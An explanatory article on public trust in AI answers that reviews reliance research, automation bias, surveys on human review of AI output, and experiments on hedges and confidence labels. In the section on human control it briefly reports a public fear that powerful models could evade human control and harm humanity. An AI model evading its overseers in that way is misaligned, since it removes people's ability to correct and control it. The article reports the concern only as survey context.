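# Public trust in AI answers and the choice between autonomous output and human supervision

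## Trust, reliance and the two choices about how AI answers reach people

Trust in AI answers is a person's attitude that they can depend on an AI system's replies. Long before chatbots, engineers and psychologists studied trust in the automatic controls of aircraft, ships and factories. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write answers in ordinary prose, have since made trust in machines a question for the general public. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that about 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, at least once a week, and that one query in four sought information. These models also hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements, so anyone who gets an answer has to decide whether to act on it.

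That decision depends on the person and on how the product delivers its answers. Some answers come on request and others appear unasked. With some products, but not others, an employee reads the answer before the customer does.

### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gave the field its working definition of trust: the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer or acting on it. Researchers measure trust by asking people and reliance by watching what they do.

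Lee and See describe a chain of steps between trust and reliance, which they took from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also matter. The same applies to AI answers. A student with an hour left may copy a reply she half doubts, while an accountant who thinks highly of a chatbot may redo its sums because he could lose his job over a mistake.

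A survey of trust and a count of accepted answers can disagree without either being faulty. Lee and See report a case from 1993 in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation went on to detect 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This shows the danger of using a questionnaire as a substitute for observation. It is only one result, from a condition in which the automation's reliability stayed constant, so it doesn't establish that trusting people make better monitors in general.

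Counts of user behaviour can miss checks that users make elsewhere. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified what users did next in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. Their label "accepting" covers anyone who carried on without visibly questioning the answer. The record contains no independent browsing, so the label doesn't distinguish users who believed a claim at once from those who confirmed it in another tab. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate scepticism, verification and reliance because a user can suspect an answer and use it anyway, or drop it without having found any error. They also warn against treating satisfaction as a sign of sensible reliance. In one search experiment they review, participants found the AI tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

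Surveys and counts also differ in scope. A survey question usually concerns "AI" as a whole, while a count concerns particular answers from a particular product. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean the degree to which someone's trust attaches to one function of a system, or to one moment, rather than to the whole system. A person whose trust is highly specific might distrust AI in general and still accept a chatbot's spelling corrections.

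### The amount of trust and the ability to tell answers apart

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual accuracy. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. As rates, overreliance is the share of wrong answers a person accepts, and underreliance is the share of right answers they reject.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. User A accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. User B accepts 80 answers at random, on average 64 right and 16 wrong. The last column shows a user who accepts every answer.

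| | User A | User B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Total accepted | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 68 | 80 |

User B's choices don't separate right answers from wrong ones, even though B looks well calibrated, accepting 80% of answers from a system that is 80% accurate. Of the answers B accepts, 80% are right, the same share as among the answers B rejects. User A accepts ten more answers than the system's accuracy would justify but still does better than B on both rates, because A has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Six of the ten answers A rejects are wrong.

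B also does worse than the person who accepts everything. Someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones should treat them all alike. Each answer is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so accepting them all is better if acting on a wrong answer does as much harm as discarding a right one. If it does more than four times as much harm, rejecting them all is better. The right amount of reliance depends on the harm from each kind of mistake as well as on accuracy.

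Computer scientists make the same distinction when they measure a model's confidence in its own answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated but has zero discrimination, meaning that its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. User B's trust in AI answers follows the same pattern.

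Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the distinction into a measurement. They compare a real person with an ideal one who follows the AI equally often but picks the best occasions for it. The gap between the two they call discrimination loss. Whatever the ideal person could still gain by following the AI more often, or less often, is reliance loss. A loose version works on the 100 answers, with an all-knowing judge as the ideal. A judge who had to accept 90 answers would take all 80 right ones and 10 wrong ones, making 10 mistakes. User A makes 18, so 10 come from accepting too many answers and 8 from choosing badly among them. All 32 of B's mistakes come from choosing badly. (Guo and colleagues' own ideal person is less gifted and knows only what the real one could have seen. If the answers contained no clue to their accuracy,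 that person would accept everything, and B's fault would be accepting too few.)

A contradiction in the experiments prompted the framework. People with an AI adviser often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet when researchers sort the mistakes, most are wrong recommendations that people accepted, which is usually called overreliance. The remedy depends on the cause. Someone who misjudges the system's overall accuracy may only need to see the figure, whereas someone who barely looks at each case may need better incentives or an interface that forces a pause. Guo and colleagues define over- and under-reliance by how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, so their numbers are not comparable with the rates in the table above.

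*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants saw a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers then computed how often a person rated a right answer higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60 across three models, while the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. (By the same measure, with ties counting half, User A scores 0.625 and User B 0.5.) On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The result is best read as an early measurement under hard conditions, because the models are old by now, most participants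 had no expertise in the subjects, and the researchers picked questions on which the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time.

Total acceptance rates are hard to interpret or compare across studies without knowing how accurate the answers were. Yazan and colleagues gave each of their 199 participants three right and three wrong chatbot answers. If User A saw that mix and kept the same habits, A would accept 82.5 answers in 100 when only 50 were right. Acceptance would exceed accuracy by 32.5 points instead of 10, even though overreliance would still be 70% and underreliance 5%.

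A person who rejects a wrong answer may also fail to find the right one. For people whose job is to review AI answers, two further rates account for this. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer notices and corrects, and the spoil rate is the share of right answers that a reviewer changes into wrong ones. If User A were a reviewer who replaced all six rejected wrong answers with right ones, A's catch rate would be 30%. If A also replaced the four rejected right answers with wrong ones, A's spoil rate would be 5%.

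### Who starts and who checks

Designers of AI products make two choices that shape trust and reliance. The first is whether the user asks for an answer or the system shows one unprompted. The second is whether a person checks the answer before anyone uses it, the product leaves checking to the user afterwards, or the answer takes effect unchecked. There is a familiar product for each of the six combinations.

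| | A person checks before use | The user checks afterwards | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The user asks** | A customer-service reply that an AI system drafts and an employee reads before sending | A general chatbot such as ChatGPT | Automatic translation of a web page for a reader who does not know the original language |
| **The system starts** | A software mark on a mammogram that a radiologist judges before reporting to the patient | An AI summary above search results | A spam filter that moves a message to the junk folder |

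The first column covers human review, also called having a human in the loop. The other two cover autonomous output, in which the answer reaches its user or takes effect without a person checking it first. Some organisations combine both approaches through selective review, where a person checks only the answers that are uncertain or high-stakes.

The columns differ in what a check can achieve. Blanchard and colleagues point out that human review happens before the user sees the answer and can improve the information itself. Disclaimers, source links and expressions of doubt can only change what the user does with the answer. The middle column describes only an opportunity to check, so a chatbot user who never opens a source belongs in practice in the column on the right.

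Search engines make it harder to separate AI answers that people request from those they don't. A person who types a query may want a list of pages, or one particular page, rather than an AI answer. Most search engines now include AI summaries, as Yazan and colleagues note, and some place them above the results. Such a summary is an unprompted answer, meaning AI output shown to someone who did not ask an AI for it. Findings about chatbot users may therefore not apply to people who use search engines. The conversations that Biswas and Lin studied come only from people who chose to open a chatbot, and so had already shown some willingness to rely on one, which searchers have not. Experiments can also make the distinction less clear. Yazan and colleagues displayed the chatbot's answer by default and kept the button to the next page inactive for ten seconds, so their participants saw an answer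 whether or not they wanted one.

### Automation bias

Putting a person between the system and the user may be less cautious than it looks, mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, even against other evidence. Research on this bias began with cockpits and control rooms. Lee and See recount how the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft, and how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground.

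Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why such failures are likely. Her main subject was the process plant, where automatic controls run the equipment and an operator watches for trouble. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also stop monitoring a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Even a diligent operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

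In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed two literatures, one on automation bias and one on complacency, which is slack monitoring of an automatic system. They proposed a single explanation for both in terms of attention. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Many of the people who now review AI drafts ordinarily work under these conditions.

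Language models make the problem worse because their correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent, as Blanchard and colleagues observe. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a well-written false answer often gives the person checking it no sign of failure.

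## What people say about trusting AI and about human review

Most Americans would accept AI doing some of the work of a medical practice, as long as a person does a final review. The most detailed evidence comes from *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) by Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and published the results on 29 October. For each of eight tasks, people could say they were open to AI doing it on its own, open to AI doing it if a human does a final review, or not open to AI doing it.

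| Task (% of US adults) | AI alone | AI with a final human review | Not open to AI | Open to AI in either form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26 | 52 | 12 | 78 |
| Scheduling an appointment | 29 | 44 | 18 | 73 |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17 | 53 | 21 | 70 |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13 | 56 | 23 | 69 |
| Analysing medical scans | 6 | 60 | 26 | 66 |
| Explaining lab results | 8 | 53 | 31 | 61 |
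| Making a diagnosis | 3 | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Deciding on an insurance claim | 5 | 38 | 46 | 43 |

(Between 8 and 11% gave none of the three answers.)

People's willingness to let AI work alone varies much more from task to task, in relative terms, than their willingness to use it at all. The share open to AI, with or without human review, falls by a little under half, from 78% for translation to 43% for insurance claims. The share who would accept AI alone falls by about nine-tenths, from 29% for scheduling to 3% for diagnosis. Among people open to AI for each task, about 60% want human review for scheduling and 94% want it for diagnosis.

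Pew says the answers depend on what is at stake. That fits most of the table, but not the last two rows. More people reject AI for insurance claims than for diagnosis, although a wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than a wrongly refused claim. This may be because patients expect a doctor's software to serve them, whereas an insurer saves money by refusing claims. The figures can't confirm this, but they suggest that people care about whose interests a system serves as well as how much damage it could do.

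Doubts about accuracy don't fully explain the demand for review either. When Pew asked how AI would affect the accuracy of diagnoses, 29% said AI would make it better, 24% said worse, and 31% were unsure. Respondents were much more pessimistic about the relationship between patient and doctor (47% worse, 10% better) and the security of health records (51% worse, 8% better). Some people may simply prefer that a doctor make the final decision, even if they don't think the software makes more mistakes.

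### What the healthcare question leaves out

Pew asked about human review without attaching a fee or delay to it. A patient choosing between a machine's reading of a scan tonight and a radiologist's next month might answer differently. Half of adults want a human to do the final review of AI translation, but the reviewer would have to be fluent in both languages, and such a person could have interpreted for the patient instead.

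Respondents also had to imagine the review for themselves. It could be a specialist studying a scan from scratch or a tired clinician clicking "approve", and research on automation bias gives good reason to think that these would catch very different numbers of errors. A middle option can also attract people with no firm view. The 47% figure for accepting diagnosis with review is therefore evidence that people want a reviewer, but it does not measure how much a reviewer helps.

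Being "open to" AI is also a weak form of approval. Pew Research Center found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for things like diagnoses and treatments, while 30% were comfortable. Since 50% are open to AI making a diagnosis in one form or the other, at least a fifth of adults seem open to it without being comfortable with it. Openness also varies widely between groups. For prescription refills, 86% of upper-income adults are open to AI, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. For insurance claims, 65% of Asian adults are open to it, compared with between 39% and 45% of White, Hispanic and Black adults.

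Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February, found that 42% of chatbot users, or 20% of all adults, use chatbots to get medical advice. No clinician reviews a general chatbot's reply before the user sees it. Yet four months later, only 3% of adults were open to AI making a diagnosis alone, and 8% to AI explaining lab results alone.

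These answers don't necessarily conflict. "Medical advice" might mean a question about cough syrup, while the June survey concerned care at a doctor's office. A person who consults a chatbot at home can ignore the reply or still see a doctor, but a patient whose clinic has replaced the doctor's judgement no longer has that choice there. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to read the table as a forecast of behaviour. Many people who would insist on human review in the clinic must be going without it at home, unless they check the answers themselves.

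### Control of AI and review of its answers

An even larger majority wants AI kept under "human control", but this is different from wanting people to review its answers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

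The newspaper reports this result alongside the fear that powerful models could evade human control and hurt humanity. Someone can want the government to prevent that and still be happy for a chatbot to answer questions without human review. Requiring an employee to read every AI-drafted email would also do little for someone who fears runaway machines. The poll is good evidence of broad public concern, but it doesn't show that people want human review of AI answers.

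People can also easily agree that a good thing is important when the question doesn't include any trade-offs. Respondents did distinguish between goals to some extent, since only about half gave the same importance to promoting technological innovation. But they didn't have to choose between control and, say, cheaper or faster services.

### More use and more worry

Americans have become more worried about AI while using it more. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 49% said they use AI chatbots, compared with 33% in August 2024. The question changed from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. The growth is probably real, because the older wording also included people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, which should if anything have made the 2024 figure higher.

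The Russian-language news article *ИИ не завоевал доверия людей, а его создатели — тем более* (bb.lv, 2026) cites another Pew survey, in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing presence in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports on a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, and 48% used it at least monthly, up 6 points in six months.

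The pattern extends beyond the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes surveys by the polling company Ipsos, which questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who said that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%. The share who said these products make them nervous also rose, by about 2 points to 52%, so many people evidently find AI both useful and unsettling.

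Worry about AI covers jobs, privacy and much else, so these findings don't show that people trust AI's answers less the more they use them. In the February survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, which has little to do with whether a chatbot's answers are true. Distrust also didn't rise on every measure. The share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both August 2024 and February 2026.

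Confidence in the government to regulate AI fell overall, but the change differed by party. *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's report on the February survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that the share of people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. That share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose 20 points to 74% among Democrats. A Republican administration had replaced a Democratic one in the meantime, so many respondents were probably judging the president's party as much as the government's ability to regulate AI.

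#### Who trusts AI more

Comparing users with non-users gives the opposite impression from the trends over time. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked 1,090 US adults in November 2025 how much they trust the information AI provides. Half said they had some or a lot of trust, but trust varied widely with how often they used AI in their personal lives.

| Personal use of AI | Some or a lot of trust | Not much trust | No trust at all |
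|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Weekly | 73% | 25% | 1% |
| Occasional | 56% | 35% | 12% |
| Never | 20% | 37% | 43% |

NORC suggests that use and trust reinforce each other. This is plausible, but a survey taken at one moment can't rule out the simpler possibility that people who already trust AI are more likely to take it up. Pew Research Center's February survey offers some support for that possibility, since 45% of people who don't use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason. More cited lack of interest (60%) or concern about their personal information (54%).

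The two explanations predict different changes in trust as AI use grows. Daily users rose from 14% of adults in April 2025 to 21% in November, and people who never use AI fell from 51% to 38%. If using AI brings people to the same level of trust as others who use it equally often, overall trust should have risen from about 43% to 50% in those seven months. This estimate applies each group's November trust level to its share of adults in April. If trusting people simply start using AI earlier, overall trust could have stayed the same. NORC measured trust only in November, so its data can't show which happened. A better test would follow the same people from before they first use AI and account for education and income, which are both associated with more use and more trust.

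Uneven adoption can also explain why trust and use move in different directions. The first people to use a new technology tend to be enthusiasts. As employers and search engines bring AI to everyone else, more of its users are doubters, so average trust among users can fall even if nobody changes their mind. People who never use a chatbot can also grow more worried because of the news. Rising national figures for use and worry are consistent with all of this, but also with people trying AI, finding made-up information in its answers and trusting it less.

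Young adults show most clearly that trust in AI's answers doesn't always go with optimism about its effects. In NORC's survey, 55% of people aged 18 to 29 had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, level with those aged 45 to 59 and well above those aged 30 to 44 (42%). They were also the most likely to use AI, but 52% of them expected it to make society worse. Pew's healthcare survey found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to worsen patients' health had risen from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while among people aged 65 and over it had fallen from 33% to 26%.

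#### Differences between countries

Employees tend to use AI more in countries where they trust it more. The Stanford HAI report includes a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Overall, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly and 53% trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% used it regularly, and trust was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it and 40% to 48% trusted it.

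The pattern is even stronger for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) describes results from the Digital News Report, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute, Oxford University's journalism research centre. Across markets, trust in chatbot news and use of chatbots for news had an R² of 0.81, meaning a linear relationship between them accounts for 81% of the variation between markets.

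Neither result shows that trust makes individuals use AI. Richer countries have established news media and professional services that people may prefer, which could lower both trust and use. The samples also differ. The Melbourne survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated, so the survey may overstate exposure to AI in Nigeria, according to Stanford's report. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% globally but didn't change in the UK or the US, based on the same Reuters Institute survey of nearly 100,000 people.

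### Trust in what, exactly

People who say they trust or distrust AI may be thinking of its answers, the companies that sell it, or the officials who are supposed to oversee it. They also think of different types of AI. When Pew asked respondents in February for the first type that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction.

This makes long-running questions about "trust in AI" hard to interpret. Realtid's *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* (2026), an article in a Swedish business publication, reports that surveys by the public relations firm Edelman show global trust in AI falling from 61% in 2019 to 49% most recently. The drop may be real, but it can't be a drop in trust in chatbot answers, because ChatGPT didn't exist in 2019 and respondents in the two surveys were judging different technologies.

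The figures below are easier to understand if one looks at what people had to trust and who was answering.

| What people had to trust | Who answered | Share expressing trust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from AI in general | US adults, 2025 | 50% (some or a lot) | NORC |
| AI answers in search results | People in six countries who see them, 2025 | 50% | Reuters Institute |
| ChatGPT | Adults in the same six countries, 2025 | 29% | Reuters Institute |
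| News from AI chatbots | Adults in many countries, 2026 | 20% | The Decoder |
| AI, with no further detail | US respondents, Edelman's latest survey | 32% | Realtid |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | US adults, 2026 | 33% (at least some confidence) | Pew Research Center |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | US adults, 2026 | 25% (at least some confidence) | Pew Research Center |

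The second and third rows come from Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The two rows are not directly comparable, because the 50% for AI search answers leaves out everyone who doesn't come across them, while the 29% for ChatGPT includes people who have barely heard of it. In most of the six countries more people trust ChatGPT than distrust it, the UK being the exception. The figure for chatbot news is low largely because it includes people who don't use chatbots for news. Of that group 17% trust it, compared with 44% of those who do use chatbots for news, and the non-users are about nine times as numerous.

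Trust in search answers also depends on the subject. The Reuters Institute found that people value the speed of these answers and the way they gather information from several places, but that trust is more conditional for topics like health and politics, where many say they verify the answer in traditional sources. This is roughly what calibrated trust requires when mistakes have serious consequences, but the finding rests on what people say they do, and observation would be needed to establish whether they really check.

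Researchers' choice of cut-off affects the result at least as much as the question they ask. NORC's 50% combines the 5% who trust AI's information a lot with the 45% who trust it somewhat. A journalist could accurately report that only 5% of Americans trust it a lot, or that about 80% trust it at least a little, since only 19% chose "no trust at all".

Wording also affects the results. Stanford HAI gives two figures for the share of Americans who trusted their own government to regulate AI in 2025. The share was 31% when Ipsos asked about regulating AI "responsibly", the lowest of any country in its survey, compared with 81% in Singapore. It was 44% when Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively". Pew's American survey of February 2026 offered five levels of confidence and a "not sure" option, and only 25% chose "some" or higher. The dates and samples differ, so wording may not explain the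 whole gap, but the 19-point spread is larger than most year-to-year changes reported as shifts in public opinion.

Some results vary less between polls. Pew found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found in September that 64% thought it was developing too fast. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, and fewer of its respondents said the pace was about right (19%, against 27% for AP-NORC) or too slow (2%, against 8%). A "not sure" option seems to draw people away from these two answers while leaving the share who say "too fast" about the same.

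Distrust of the people who run AI companies is deeper than distrust of AI answers. bb.lv reports a poll by the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab that asked 1,088 people, aged 18 to 34 according to Realtid, whether they trusted nine leading figures in the industry to act responsibly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had the best result, with 65% distrusting him, while 81% distrusted Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company. A person can consistently think that a chatbot usually gets facts right and that its maker would sell their data. More accurate answers would not reduce distrust of the maker, and neither would a reviewer employed by the same company.

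None of these surveys can show whether people trust AI too much or too little, because they don't measure the accuracy of the products respondents had in mind. The 80% of daily users who trust AI's information could be sensibly using it for things it does well, or they could be the people most at risk of relying on it too much.

### Whether "reviewed by a human" restores trust

People are more comfortable with news when a human is involved, and much more comfortable when the human leads the work than when the human only oversees it. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, 43% with news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by a human.

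More recent figures suggest that wider use has not made people warm to automated news. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) adds Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six countries. As Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports, 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, compared with 24% in 2025, yet still only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. (The larger set of countries may account for some of the growth in use.)

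This result is very different from that of the American healthcare survey, where adding a final human review raised acceptance of AI diagnosis from 3% to 50%. Some of the difference comes from the questions. Pew let people choose the arrangement they would accept, so everyone who wanted a safeguard could pick it. Pew's results also show that people are less likely to say they are comfortable with AI than to say they are open to it. And readers have plenty of human-made news to turn to, while a patient may not be able to get an appointment.

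Survey questions that describe several arrangements encourage people to compare them, but in daily life a person usually sees one answer with one label. Experiments imitate this by showing everyone the same content and changing only its stated source, so any difference in ratings must come from the label.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Nature Medicine, 2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde had 2,280 participants across two studies read scenarios in which patients obtained medical advice. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers attributed it to a human physician, an AI, or both. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to an AI, and said they would be less willing to follow it, even when the label also named a physician.

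Pew's respondents preferred AI with a human reviewer to AI alone, while Reis and colleagues found that people think less of advice from a physician and an AI than of the same advice from a physician alone. Both findings can be true if people rank a human first, a human with AI second and AI last. A clinic that starts using AI drafts and says so may therefore lose some of its patients' trust, even if a doctor reviews every draft and the advice is as good as before.

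In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. The researchers traced it to an assumption that AI had written the headline with no human supervision. If so, a clearer label that tells readers about the supervision should remove some of the penalty, at least for headlines.

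The evidence best supports the view that human review partly restores trust, by an amount that depends on the subject and on what people think the human did, which the phrase "Reviewed by a human" leaves vague. Participants in the medical experiment judged advice given to someone else in an imaginary scenario, and their willingness to follow it was self-reported rather than observed. A more convincing test would compare a plain AI label with one stating that a named specialist had examined the case independently, and then measure whether people follow the advice.

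Labels can only work if people notice them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 24% of people across the nine countries said they had seen a label in the past week on content made with AI's help, and 20% said they had seen a bullet-point news summary by AI. In the Ipsos survey, 79% agreed that products and services should have to disclose their use of AI. Yet in Pew's February survey, 10% of Americans weren't sure whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

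A label such as "reviewed by a human" can also raise trust without the answers being any better. Readers can't tell from the label whether the reviewer catches most errors or almost none. People want more than accuracy from human involvement. In one well-known experiment, participants used an algorithm's forecasts more readily when they could adjust them, even though their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate.

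## How the wording and form of an answer change trust

People who read a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject have little to judge it by except how sure it sounds, how long it is, whether it gives reasons and whether it links to sources. Researchers have varied these features one at a time and recorded how many right and wrong answers people accept. Both numbers matter because a feature that lowers them equally makes people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

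Four of the experiments below used advice that was right about half the time, which gives researchers plenty of wrong answers to study. Such frequent errors also make caution more useful than it would be with a more accurate product, so participants' overall scores are a poor guide to everyday use. Separate results for right and wrong answers are more informative, although people may read less carefully once they have found a system to be usually right.

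### Hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether people rely less on an AI system that expresses doubt. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw replies that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. For one of these groups, half the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

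First-person hedges raised the share of questions that people answered correctly from 64% to 73%. With impersonal hedges the share was 68%, an increase that could be due to chance. The group with no AI scored 74%, because the system's wrong answers lowered accuracy more than its right answers raised it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any reply | 89% | 67% |
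| First-person group, replies without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, replies with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, replies without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, replies with a hedge | 83% | 52% |
| No AI (people who reached the same answer anyway) | 78% | 35% |

(These estimates come from an exploratory analysis that used several statistical models, so comparisons between groups are approximate.)

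People accepted nearly half the wrong answers even when a first-person hedge preceded them. The table also complicates the finding that first-person hedges work better. Compared with unhedged replies in the same group, impersonal hedges changed people's responses more than first-person hedges did. The first-person group did better overall partly because its members were also warier of unhedged replies, accepting 56% of the wrong ones rather than 67%. A system that sometimes expresses doubt in the first person may make people more careful with all its answers.

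The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably improved accuracy by prompting people to look elsewhere for information. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged replies and 23% of the rest. By searching, they could find out whether the answer was right. If they had had no way to check, random hedges would probably have caused about as many wrong answers as they prevented.

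People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system in future than people who saw no hedges (2.9 against 3.3 on a five-point scale), although the two groups rated its trustworthiness about the same. A company whose chatbot admits doubt could therefore lose customers to one whose chatbot doesn't. Most of the 186 people who saw hedges thought the system couldn't answer the question properly, but a few thought it was avoiding blame or trying to seem human. Readers who think a hedge is only there to avoid blame have little reason to check that particular answer.

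### The model's confidence and the reader's

A real product could place hedges where the model's confidence is lowest. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and researchers can sometimes read these probabilities directly. Steyvers and colleagues define "model confidence" as the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer relative to the other options. For trivia questions with no set options, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true". "Human confidence" is the reader's estimate, from the text alone, of how likely the answer is to be correct.

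The paper defines the calibration gap as the difference between the reader's confidence in an answer and the model's own. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the reader and the model separate right answers from wrong ones. In one example of the calibration gap, a model picks a wrong option with a confidence of 0.46, and a reader who sees its explanation puts the chance that the option is right at 0.95.

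Both gaps appeared in the first experiment, where readers saw ordinary explanations. In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write each explanation in nine versions, combining three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. Both gaps narrowed when the confidence expressed in the explanation matched the model's confidence in its answer. The model's probabilities contain information about which answers are wrong, but ordinary wording leaves out much of this information.

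A study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy (UC Irvine, 2025). A writer could therefore raise or lower readers' trust in an answer by lengthening or shortening the explanation, without changing the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that this fits older psychology research, which found that people favour longer and more detailed explanations. They add that companies often train models on people's preferences between answers, which probably helps explain why chatbots give supporting detail by default. Fluency may have a similar effect, since readers who lack the time or knowledge to assess an argument tend to judge it by how well it reads.

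### Confidence labels

Some systems attach a separate confidence rating to each answer, which is harder to overlook than a phrase in the text. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested such ratings experimentally in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For each puzzle, they answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI system and could change their answer. A label described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

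The advice was right for ten of the 20 puzzles. The confidence label matched the advice in eight puzzles, meaning it was high when the advice was right or low when the advice was wrong. It was reversed in seven and in the middle for the other five. Advice with matched labels raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points over their first attempts, while advice with reversed labels raised it by 2 points, which is hard to distinguish from no improvement.

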